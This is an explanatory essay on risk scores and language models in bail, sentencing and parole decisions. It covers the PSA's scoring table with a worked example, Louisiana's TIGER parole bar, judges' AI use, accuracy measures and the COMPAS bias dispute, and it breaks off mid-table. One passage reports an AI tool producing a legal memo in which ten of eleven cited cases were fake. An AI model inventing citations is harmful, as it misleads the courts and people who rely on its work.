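# AI in criminal sentencing and other decisions about fundamental rights: when to withhold it and how to supervise it

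## The decisions at stake and how AI enters them

Criminal courts decide who waits for trial in jail, who goes to prison and for how long, and parole boards decide who leaves prison early. Since at least the 1990s, some courts and parole boards have consulted risk scores, which are numbers or categories that estimate how likely a person is to face a new arrest or conviction, or to miss a court date. In the last few years, judges have also begun to use language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can read a case file and write anything from a short answer to a full judgment. Welfare agencies, police forces and employers use related tools. The open questions are which of these decisions should involve AI at all, and who should check the AI when it is used. Sentencing is the hardest case, because a sentence serves several purposes and a forecast helps with only some of them.

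### One case from arrest to parole

Suppose police in an American city arrest a 23-year-old man for burglary. Procedure differs from state to state, but the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Justice System* outlines the usual order. A prosecutor decides whether to charge him. If he is charged, he must appear before a judge or magistrate without unnecessary delay. The judge tells him the charges, decides whether there is probable cause to hold him and, if he cannot pay for a lawyer, assigns one at public expense.

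At this hearing or a later one, the judge also decides on bail. The man may go home on a promise to return, on a financial bond or on conditions such as regular drug tests, or he may stay in jail. Bail traditionally served to make sure that defendants came back for trial, but many jurisdictions now also let judges detain people accused of serious offenses whom they consider dangerous. Both concerns require predictions, which judges often base on facts such as the man's address, job, family ties and drug use. The decision can cost someone his liberty before any court has convicted him. Bail is also the easiest stage for researchers to study, because court and police records soon show whether a released defendant came back or was arrested again. There are no such records for defendants who stayed in jail.

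The man may plead guilty, sometimes after negotiating with the prosecutor, and then there is no trial. If he pleads not guilty, a jury decides whether he committed the burglary, or a judge alone if he prefers. His rights to a lawyer, a jury and due process matter most at this stage. A risk score doesn't help to decide what he did in the past, because it could show at most that people with his record often offend.

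After a conviction, the judge usually chooses the punishment. A probation agency may report on the defendant's background, and at a hearing both sides can raise circumstances that make the offense more or less serious. Sentences range from a fine or probation to house arrest or prison, although statutes often set a minimum or a range. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of a sentence* (2020) requires federal judges to state their reasons for the sentence in open court. Defendants could spend years in prison. They also have an interest in being treated the same as others who did the same thing, and in hearing reasons they can contest on appeal.

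If he goes to prison, he may become eligible for parole, which is conditional release before the end of the term. A parole board decides whether to release him, and it can send him back if he breaks the conditions. This decision resembles the one at bail, except that the board can also consider his behavior during years in custody.

### What a sentence is for

Under federal law, a sentence should provide just punishment for the offense (desert), discourage crime (deterrence), protect the public from further crimes by this defendant (incapacitation) and provide training or treatment (rehabilitation). It must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve these four aims. The judge must also consider the need to avoid unwarranted disparities between defendants with similar records and similar conduct.

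The list reflects an old disagreement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) sets out. Consequentialists justify punishment by its effects, retributivists justify it by what the offender deserves, and mixed theories try to respect both. A score that puts the burglar's chance of rearrest within two years at 40% bears directly on incapacitation. It bears somewhat on rehabilitating and deterring him, since it suggests how much reoffending there is to prevent, but the judge cannot learn from it which program would work or whether a longer term would deter him. It gives the judge almost no information about deterring other people, and none about what the burglar deserves, which depends on what he did and how far he was to blame.

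Risk and blame are easy to confuse. Young people reoffend more often than older people, so the man's age raises his risk score, yet many courts treat youth as a reason to blame an offender less. *Risk Assessment in Criminal Sentencing* (2016) lists this confusion among the main problems with the practice. It also notes that some theories of sentencing rely on risk assessment while others rule it out.

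One compromise is to set the limits of punishment by desert and consider risk only within them. Christopher Lewis reports that under the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures, the aim of reducing crime cannot justify a punishment outside the range proportionate to the offense and the offender's blame. Slobogin (2021) proposes a full system of this kind, in which sentence ranges would follow desert and expert parole boards would use risk assessment instruments to settle the length and kind of punishment within the range. A strict retributivist will still object that two equally guilty burglars could serve different terms because of their risk assessments. The reply is that judges were already basing sentences on predictions without these instruments. Lewis quotes the US Supreme Court in *Jurek v. Texas*, a death penalty case: "any sentencing authority must predict a convicted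 person's probable future conduct". That reply seems right as a description of what courts do, but it does not show that a forecast deserves much weight.

### Unequal treatment, intended and unintended

Arguments about these tools repeatedly involve two legal concepts, invidious discrimination and disparate impact. Invidious discrimination means treating people worse because of race, sex, religion or another protected trait, without a legally accepted justification. For example, a judge discriminates invidiously by giving a Black burglar a longer sentence because of his race than a white burglar with the same record and offense. Disparate impact means a worse outcome for one group under a rule that does not mention the group. It can occur without a hostile motive, and the law forbids it in some fields and tolerates it in others.

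Louisiana's parole law is a likely example of disparate impact. Under the 2024 law, prisoners can get a parole hearing only if a risk score named TIGER rates them low-risk. The score's inputs include work history, age at first arrest and earlier marijuana convictions. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that Black people use illegal drugs at about the same rate as white people but are arrested and convicted for it more often because police patrol their neighborhoods more heavily. A score that counts convictions would then partly reflect where police patrol. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of the state's prisoners, more than double their share of the state's population. The disparate impact is an inference from the score's inputs, and a count of ratings by race would be better evidence.

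### Scores, predictors and language models

In this field, "AI" covers very different tools. The most common in criminal justice is the points-based score. Its designers pick a short list of facts, such as age and number of past convictions, and give each a fixed weight. The score is the weighted total, which anyone with the list and the weights could work out on paper. The weights often come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the values that best fit past outcomes.

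A machine-learned predictor uses the same sort of records, but the computer determines the form of the calculation. One type, the random forest, builds many decision trees, each a chain of simple questions about the person, and combines the trees' predictions. It can pick up patterns that a sum of points misses, for instance that a long criminal record means something different at age 20 than at 60.

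Language models, by contrast, have no fixed list of inputs. They take whatever text the user supplies and return prose, which may or may not contain a probability.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions and concluded that most of the tools courts and parole boards use to estimate risk are simple scores based on old statistical techniques. These include the two most famous American tools, the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up nine factors, and COMPAS, a commercial product whose formula outsiders have had to reconstruct. They found only one machine-learned predictor in use, a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board, but their search was not exhaustive and leaned heavily on American studies, so there may be others. They suggest that machine-learned models may have spread slowly in part because they are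 more opaque than older ones. The evidence that such models predict crime any better is also mixed, possibly because machine learning gains most from rich data such as images and text, whereas a risk file holds a handful of facts.

An objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. For example, opacity is a fair complaint about a language model but a weak one about a published nine-item checklist.

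### Deciding, advising and checking

A system's power over a case is separate from how it works, as Louisiana's TIGER score shows. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed TIGER about a decade ago to match prisoners with classes and counseling that might keep them from returning to prison. From 2018, the parole board also considered the score as advice. LSU describes a man who left Angola prison after 44 years in part because TIGER rated him low risk. A less favorable rating did not rule out release. In 2021 the board voted unanimously to release Alonzo Allen, who had a moderate rating, after his warden praised his work on his addictions and one board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong.

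Since August 2024, a moderate or high rating on the same score has automatically barred a prisoner from parole. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair, had the same rating as Allen and a similar criminal history. Two months before his hearing, he learned by letter that he was no longer eligible. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though some of them could not have sought parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses scores to rule out large groups of prisoners automatically. Most of the inputs are facts about a prisoner's past, so prisoners can do almost nothing to improve their ratings. The score alone can rule out parole but cannot grant it, because a prisoner with a low rating still goes before a human board, which can refuse.

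ProPublica later counted 185 releases on parole in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before. The algorithm does not explain all of the drop. The same law required a unanimous vote and three years of clean conduct instead of one, Landry appointed five of the seven board members, and an earlier reform had already removed the easier cases. The rule has remained in place despite criticism, and in May 2026 *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) still described Landry as having largely ceded the board's power to an algorithm.

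Elsewhere, AI normally gives advice, which is harder to evaluate than it seems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a score may predict reasonably well but no better than judges do, or may predict better than judges but change nothing because they ignore it. Evidence that a score is accurate therefore cannot by itself show that giving it to judges improves their decisions.

AI can also check human decisions. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) describes a Bulgarian system that learns from anonymized court decisions and drafts judicial documents. (CEPEJ is the commission on the efficiency of justice of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organization.) The plan is for the system to detect inconsistent rulings as well.

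Discussions of these arrangements often use the word "defer", which can mean three different acts. *Withholding* is not using an AI system for a kind of decision at all, permanently or until certain conditions hold. A legislature that kept risk scores out of sentencing would be withholding them. *Handing over* is when an AI system passes a particular case to a human instead of deciding it, for example because the file lacks facts needed for the score. *Following* is when a human adopts the system's recommendation. Some Louisiana board members followed TIGER even when it was only advice, and refused anyone with a moderate or high rating. Allen's panel did the opposite, which is an override. (In England and Wales, a court can also defer a sentence, meaning postpone it, and the Sentencing Council notes that a 2026 act raised the limit from six months to twelve.) Lawmakers and chief judges can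 withhold a system, its designers set the conditions for handing over, and the judge in the case chooses whether to follow its recommendation.

### How common the use is now

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) now provides a usable estimate of language model use in US federal courts. It reports a short survey emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from a list of 1,738 active judges in proportion to the four main types of judge. The 112 responses, a rate of 22.3%, give a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. Research tools built into legal databases were more popular than general chatbots.

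Few judges reported delegating decisions to AI or coming close to it. The most common task was legal research, at 30.0%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents for the case file. Of the 110 judges, five (4.5%) said they used it to "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) to "make decisions". Two judges are too few to support any estimate, and the question did not specify the type of decision.

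The breakdown by type of judge matters more for criminal justice. Bankruptcy judges, who do not sentence anyone, were the most frequent users, with 32.2% using AI at least weekly. Among district judges, who pass federal sentences, 13.9% did so and 46.5% had never used it. These groups are small (43 district judges answered), so the gap is suggestive at best. The list of tools also contained only chatbots and legal research products, so a judge who reads a risk score in every criminal file could honestly have answered "never".

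The main worry is non-response, because judges who like AI may have been more likely to answer, or more likely to keep quiet about it. Even so, the random sample is a large improvement on other evidence. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) says the researchers know of no earlier random-sample study of federal judges' use of AI. In a National Center for State Courts study of early adopters, covered in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, every participating judge used generative AI. Anecdotes also suggest high use. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes a Florida magistrate judge who used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

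Judges have no common policy on whether their staff may use AI. Of those Jaitley and colleagues surveyed, a third permit it, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. Bad experiences explain some of the caution. Out of curiosity, one judge's law clerk asked an AI tool for a legal memo, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

In Europe, CEPEJ keeps an inventory of digital and AI tools for the justice system, which had reached 176 entries by June 2026, most of them European. Of the 51 tools added for 2025, 33 fall at least partly under "decision support", a category that includes both programs that summarize documents and programs that calculate scales for sentencing and compensation. A large share of the new entries are language models for research and drafting. CEPEJ knows of no fully automated decisions without human supervision. The inventory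 shows which tools exist, but unlike a survey it gives little information about how often they are used, and some entries are still pilots. It also omits what CEPEJ calls "shadow AI", the unauthorized use of public chatbots by people who work in the courts.

According to CEPEJ, AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but there is so far no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. Part of the reason is that countries have not yet set up systematic ways to collect data on how these tools affect cases.

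## How a risk score is built and reaches the judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points-based score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges who are deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The foundation that paid for it, now named Arnold Ventures, publishes the whole formula, so a defense lawyer can recompute a client's score.

According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built the PSA from records from 2001 to 2011. They gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and used about 750,000 in which the defendant had been free for at least part of the time before trial. The data lacked outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail, a gap known as the selective labels problem, which affects any tool that learns from past release decisions. The researchers tested hundreds of factors, including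 employment, housing, drug use and mental health. Factors that required an interview did not improve the predictions, so the final version uses only age, the current charge and the criminal record.

### Nine inputs and three scores

The PSA scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points. The nine inputs take up eleven rows here because two rows combine other inputs.

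| Fact about the defendant | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offense is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge was pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
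| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (4 if twice or more) | 1 (2 if twice or more) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A risk score depends heavily on how its factors are defined. The Utah Judiciary's *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) excludes juvenile records and offenses that cannot lead to jail. It counts a missed court date only if the court issued a warrant, and an earlier sentence only if it was for at least 14 days. Its list of common violent offenses includes robbery but not burglary.

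Suppose the 23-year-old arrested for burglary has one earlier conviction, a misdemeanor theft for which a judge sentenced him to 30 days in jail. He also missed a court date last year and had a shoplifting charge pending when the burglary happened. For the risk of missing court, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, and the total of 4 converts to a score of 4. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor, 1 for the missed date and 2 for the jail sentence, and the total of 7 converts to a score of 5. For the risk of a new violent arrest, he gets only 2 points, and the flag requires at least 4.

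Small differences in the facts change these scores a lot. If the same man were 22, he would have 9 points for risk of a new arrest and the top score of 6. Without the shoplifting charge, he would have 4 points and a score of 3. That charge counts even if the prosecutor later drops it.

The weights come from a logistic regression. Lowenkamp told the Stanford group that he and his colleague based them on odds ratios, which measure how much each fact multiplies the odds of the outcome, and rounded them to make scoring easier. Odds ratios are multiplied together, and only their logarithms can be added, so the points are a simplification of the fitted model. The total doesn't give a probability, which has to be worked out by counting what happened to people with each score.

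### From scores to a recommendation

Each jurisdiction writes its own policy for matching the burglar's scores to recommended conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this policy a release conditions matrix. One county might recommend releasing him with a monthly phone call, while its neighbor recommends close supervision for the same scores. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, note that Utah lets counties customize their frameworks and that San Francisco raises supervision for certain charges above the level based on the scores alone. The prediction and the recommendation arrive on the same printout, but the national data support only the prediction.

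In Utah, software computes the PSA when a jail books someone, and according to the Utah Judiciary's *Frequently Asked Questions* the judge has the report within 24 hours of the arrest. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran a research trial in four Utah counties and describe in *Triage Score* what the judge saw. There was no hearing, and the judge had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history search the judge chose to run and, in some cases, the PSA. The printout showed the scores, the nine inputs, the past events behind them and the recommendation, which the judge could override. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to merge the three scores into one or calculate them by hand.

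According to the Utah courts, before the PSA was introduced, judges at this stage received only the account of the arrest, and many relied on a standard list of bail amounts. The PSA therefore also gives judges the defendant's criminal record, which might help them even without a score.

### COMPAS and the presentence report

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Equivant, formerly Northpointe, is best known for a dispute over its treatment of Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its unpublished formula seems to be close to a weighted sum like the PSA's. If so, the two differ more in what a defendant can contest than in their mathematics. The burglar's lawyer can show that three of his seven points for a new arrest come from an unproven shoplifting charge. With COMPAS, she could correct a wrong fact but could not tell how much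 it had affected the score.

At sentencing, a score typically reaches the judge through the presentence report. A probation officer interviews the defendant, collects records, completes the risk assessment instrument and includes the result with an account of the offense and the defendant's background. Eric Loomis's presentence report in Wisconsin contained COMPAS scores, which led to the best-known American appeal over the use of risk scores at sentencing. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) lists studies of instruments completed for presentence reports or assessments in Britain, Canada and Singapore.

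Many of these instruments cover more of a person's life than the PSA does. One example is the LS/CMI, named in an Oregon rule quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). Its eight domains include education and employment, family, leisure and companions. The broader instruments are meant both to estimate risk and to identify problems that a program could address. They also leave more to the judgment of the person filling them in. Fazel and colleagues found that agreement between raters mostly ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a low of 0.68 for the LS/CMI's total score. Two officers could therefore give the same defendant somewhat different scores.

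### What an accuracy figure means for one person

Researchers usually summarize accuracy with the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the AUCs as 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and did not involve the tool's developers. AUCs were typically higher in smaller studies and in developers' own studies. Fourteen of the 16 studies had a high risk of bias, although the checklist used to judge this was made for medicine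 and may be too strict for crime data. Many of the studies assessed people entering probation or leaving prison, so they are indirect evidence about defendants awaiting sentence.

The same instrument can perform better in one place than another. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues found that the PSA had AUCs of 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new arrests and only 0.584 for the violence flag. In a South Dakota county, Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) rated the PSA fair at predicting new arrests but poor at predicting missed court dates. Such verbal ratings deserve little weight because the scales vary. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research*, summarizing a study from Fulton County, Georgia, describes an AUC of 0.65 as good, while the scale used in New Mexico would rate it fair.

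An AUC of 0.70 means that, given one defendant who will reoffend and one who won't, the score ranks the first as riskier 70% of the time. But a judge has one defendant and wants to know how likely he is to reoffend, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all defendants who reoffend. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, estimates that with an AUC of about 0.70, a "high risk" label is right about 70% of the time if half of all defendants reoffend, 25% of the time if a tenth do and 10% of the time if 3% do.

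In data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS gave its "high risk" label for violence to 39.6% of the people who later had a violent offense on record and to 9.2% of those who did not, which is its false positive rate. If 30 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested for violence if released, the label would go to about 12 of those 30 and 89 of the other 970 at these rates. Only about 12% of the labeled defendants would be arrested for violence if released. For the label to be right half the time, the labeling rate among the 30 would have to be 32 times the rate among the other 970. In Broward County, the rate among people who later had a violent offense on record was 4.3 times the rate among those who did not.

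Violent reoffending was much more common in the Broward data (17.3%), where the label was right 47% of the time. Pollanen's projection depends on the tool separating people equally well where violence is rarer. Results for the PSA suggest that the projection is about right. In New Mexico, 12.7% of defendants with the PSA's violence flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 4.7% of those without it. In Harris County, Texas, the figures were 10.2% and 3.6%.

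Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, reject the claim that violence before trial is too rare to predict, because risk assessment tools predict it much better than chance. This is compatible with Pollanen's result. Flagged defendants are roughly three times as likely as others to be arrested for violence, and nearly nine in ten flagged defendants are not. Their higher risk might justify extra supervision, but the large share who are not arrested for violence is a serious problem for anyone who wants to jail people because they were flagged.

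### Calibration and the choice of a threshold

A tool can rank people well and still be wrong about how risky they are. It is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens, so that about 30 of every 100 people scored at 30% have the outcome. If a tool reported twice everyone's true risk, its AUC would not change, because AUC measures only ranking, but a judge who took the numbers literally would detain too many people.

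Only two of the 36 studies in Fazel and colleagues' review reported calibration. Both concerned Static-99, an instrument for sexual reoffending, and in one the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. Studies probably neglect calibration because many tools produce points or a category instead of a probability, so there is no forecast to test. An AUC can still be calculated for these tools because it needs only the order of the scores. Government agencies also often pay developers to evaluate their own tools, according to the review, and outside replications are rare.

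OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of violent reoffending after prison, shows that better reporting is possible. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined its calibration and AUC, which was 0.71, at thresholds fixed in advance. But Seena Fazel helped develop OxRec and co-wrote this study, so it would not count as independent under the review's rule.

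For the PSA, one can make a rough check by comparing the original data with New Mexico's.

| Score for a new arrest | New arrests, original data | New arrests, New Mexico | Defendants in New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.0% | 2,310 |
| 2 | 15% | 12.2% | 2,825 |
| 3 | 23% | 20.3% | 2,158 |
| 4 | 30% | 28.1% | 1,940 |
| 5 | 48% | 34.0% | 867 |
| 6 | 55% | 40.4% | 772 |

The order holds in both places, but the burglar's score of 5 meant a 48% chance of a new arrest in the original data and 34% in New Mexico, where the cases were all felonies. The true gap may be smaller, because the report describes its sample as released defendants but lists 16.6% of them as not released, and people in jail have little chance to be arrested again.

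Someone also has to decide which scores count as "high risk". If New Mexico used the label only for a score of 6, it would cover 772 people, of whom about 310 had a new arrest and 460 did not. It would miss about 1,800 others who had a new arrest. If the label started at 4, it would cover just over half of those with a new arrest, but also about 2,430 people without one. Choosing a cutoff means judging how many people a court should detain needlessly to prevent one crime, which statistics cannot settle.

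Kentucky requires labels such as "low" and "high", and one of the PSA's designers set the cutoffs for them. Pollanen cites a cost-benefit analysis by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, which concluded that only a risk well above 50% would justify detention. If that is right, even a score of 6 would rarely be enough, especially since the new arrest could be for shoplifting.

### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

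The PSA's "new criminal activity" means an arrest for any criminal or traffic offense that can carry jail time. It therefore includes the mistaken arrest of an innocent person but not a burglary for which no one is ever arrested. Like the convictions used in Louisiana's TIGER score, arrests partly reflect where police patrol, so a tool can predict arrests accurately without predicting crime equally well.

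Desmarais, Monahan and Austin accept that official records contain bias, and recommend also testing tools against convictions, filed charges and people's own reports, especially for serious crimes. That would help, but convictions and charges also begin with police work, and defendants have reasons not to report their crimes. The sentencing studies already use a mixture of new arrests, charges, convictions and returns to prison, which is one reason their results are hard to compare. Most of the larger American studies could search only one state's records, so they counted anyone who moved away and offended elsewhere as not having reoffended.

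### Predicting risk and predicting the effect of a decision

A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene. Even a perfect estimate would not predict whether bail or prison would change the outcome, which the judge needs to know. *Triage Score* shows this difference by sorting defendants into four types according to what they would do under each of two decisions.

| Type | If released without bail | If required to post cash bail |
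|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

Backlash is plausible because, as the Utah courts point out, even a short stay in jail can cause people to lose their jobs, homes or custody of their children.

In an invented example, two groups of 100 defendants each have a 40% risk of a new arrest if released. The first group has 35 preventable, 5 hopeless, 58 safe and 2 backlash defendants, so cash bail would cut new arrests from 40 to 7. The second has 5 preventable, 35 hopeless, 50 safe and 10 backlash defendants, so cash bail would raise new arrests from 40 to 45. A perfectly calibrated risk score would be the same for both groups, because it adds the preventable and hopeless defendants together. The effect of bail depends on the number of preventable defendants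 minus the number of backlash defendants.

Courts cannot easily learn this from experience. A safe defendant and a preventable one both stay out of trouble on bail, so their records look identical, although only the preventable defendant needed bail. Imai and colleagues estimate average results and do not claim to identify any individual's type. They assume that defendants with the same information on file are comparable whichever way the judge decided. This assumption is more credible than usual in Utah, where they obtained the materials that the judges saw. They offer a method for evaluating decisions but have not built a triage score that a court could use.

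The problem is harder at sentencing because more options produce more types. Two options produce four types, and the four options the Utah judges distinguished, including low bail, high bail and detention without bail, produce 16. A sentencing judge may choose among probation, treatment programs and many possible prison terms, which produce far more.

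## How discrimination enters a score and how it is measured

Neither the PSA nor COMPAS uses race as an input, yet either can produce worse results for Black defendants than for white ones. This can happen because the outcome a tool predicts is biased, its inputs differ between groups, its designers have too little data on a small group, or they chose the wrong target. One tool can have all of these problems, and fixing one does not fix the others.

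### Where the bias comes from

Unequal policing distorts arrest data, especially for drug offenses. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites evidence that police arrest Black Americans for these offenses at more than twice the rate of white Americans, a gap that surveys of drug use and sales do not explain. A tool trained on arrests would therefore overstate Black defendants' risk of drug offending relative to white defendants'. Testing the tool against later arrests would not reveal this, because those arrests would have the same distortion.

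For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, therefore mention predicting arrests for violent crime as a common way to reduce the bias. Such arrests are rarer, however, and the PSA's violence flag predicted them poorly in New Mexico. *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Systems*, a submission by Amnesty International, is stricter about police use. It calls for a ban on predictive policing systems that profile people, arguing that discrimination is too deeply ingrained in the data. It also warns that language models can absorb stereotypes from their training text.

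Many inputs also partly stand in for race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so a tool that adds points for youth will add them more often for Black defendants. Age may still be a legitimate input, because young people of all races reoffend more than older people. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that nearly every common predictor correlates with race or another protected trait, and that researchers disagree about which ones count as proxies.

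Discrimination against small groups is harder to measure because there is less data about them. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study of defendants in Broward County, Florida, estimated that Native American defendants had about four times the odds of a medium or high score as comparable white defendants. But the standard error was so large that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly lower odds than white defendants to 18 times their odds. These data are therefore not enough to tell whether COMPAS treats Native Americans fairly, and a tool trained on so few of them would be unreliable for them.

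Finally, the designers may choose the wrong outcome to predict. If police often arrest members of one group for minor offenses, a score that predicts any new arrest will make that group look dangerous even if its members rarely hurt anyone. Amsterdam had a similar problem with a model that screened welfare applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model learned from past investigations which applications were "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

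### Leaving out race and sex

Deleting race from the data does not solve any of these problems. It removes one way to discriminate but leaves others. Until the 1960s, for example, American officials used literacy tests, which did not mention race, to keep Black citizens from voting. Deleting every input that correlates with race would go further, but would leave a tool with almost nothing to predict from.

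Leaving sex out of a risk score can make the score unfair. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records in many jurisdictions, so a tool that ignores sex overstates their risk. In Broward County, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Across the scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored about two points lower. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would therefore jail some women while releasing riskier men. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

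Other tools have the same flaw. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarizes a 2016 study by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp of the tool that federal probation officers use after conviction. The tool predicted arrests well for both sexes but overestimated how likely women were to reoffend. *Comparing meters to yards*, which covers 241,596 young people in ten states, reports that tools described as gender-neutral often put girls in too high a risk category.

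The same remedy does not work for race. ProPublica found that Black defendants in Broward reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants in every COMPAS risk category, so a model that included race would probably give them higher scores. Some of that difference may come from policing, in which case the higher scores would partly reflect policing rather than the defendants' own conduct. With sex, the remedy lowers the scores of people whom the tool had overrated, and there is less reason to doubt the arrest data.

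### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its journalists had used Florida's open-records laws to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anyone above 4, labeled "medium" or "high", as flagged. These were the results for defendants it could follow for two years.

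| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

"Reoffended" here means having a new offense on record. ProPublica emphasized the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged, and the tool failed to flag white reoffenders far more often than Black ones.

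Northpointe replied that these were the wrong numbers. A flag meant about the same thing for both races, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, and the tool ranked people about equally well in each group. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, who helped design the PSA, also defended COMPAS, showing that its scores were calibrated by race. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the product, but that it looks very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

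Some critics also thought that flagging every defendant who scored above 4 set the bar too low. But when ProPublica counted only "high" scores, the disparity grew, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk. Differences in criminal history explain part of the gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

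According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also made a mistake in constructing its dataset that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Both groups' base rates and positive predictive values in the table are therefore probably too high. The error hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

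Chouldechova showed that the two sides' numbers are tied together by arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses and FPR the false positive rate. In a group of N people, *p*N reoffend and the tool flags *p*N × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)N people who do not reoffend gives

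FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates of reoffending. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (PPV = 0.6), and it misses 40% of reoffenders (FNR = 0.4).

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
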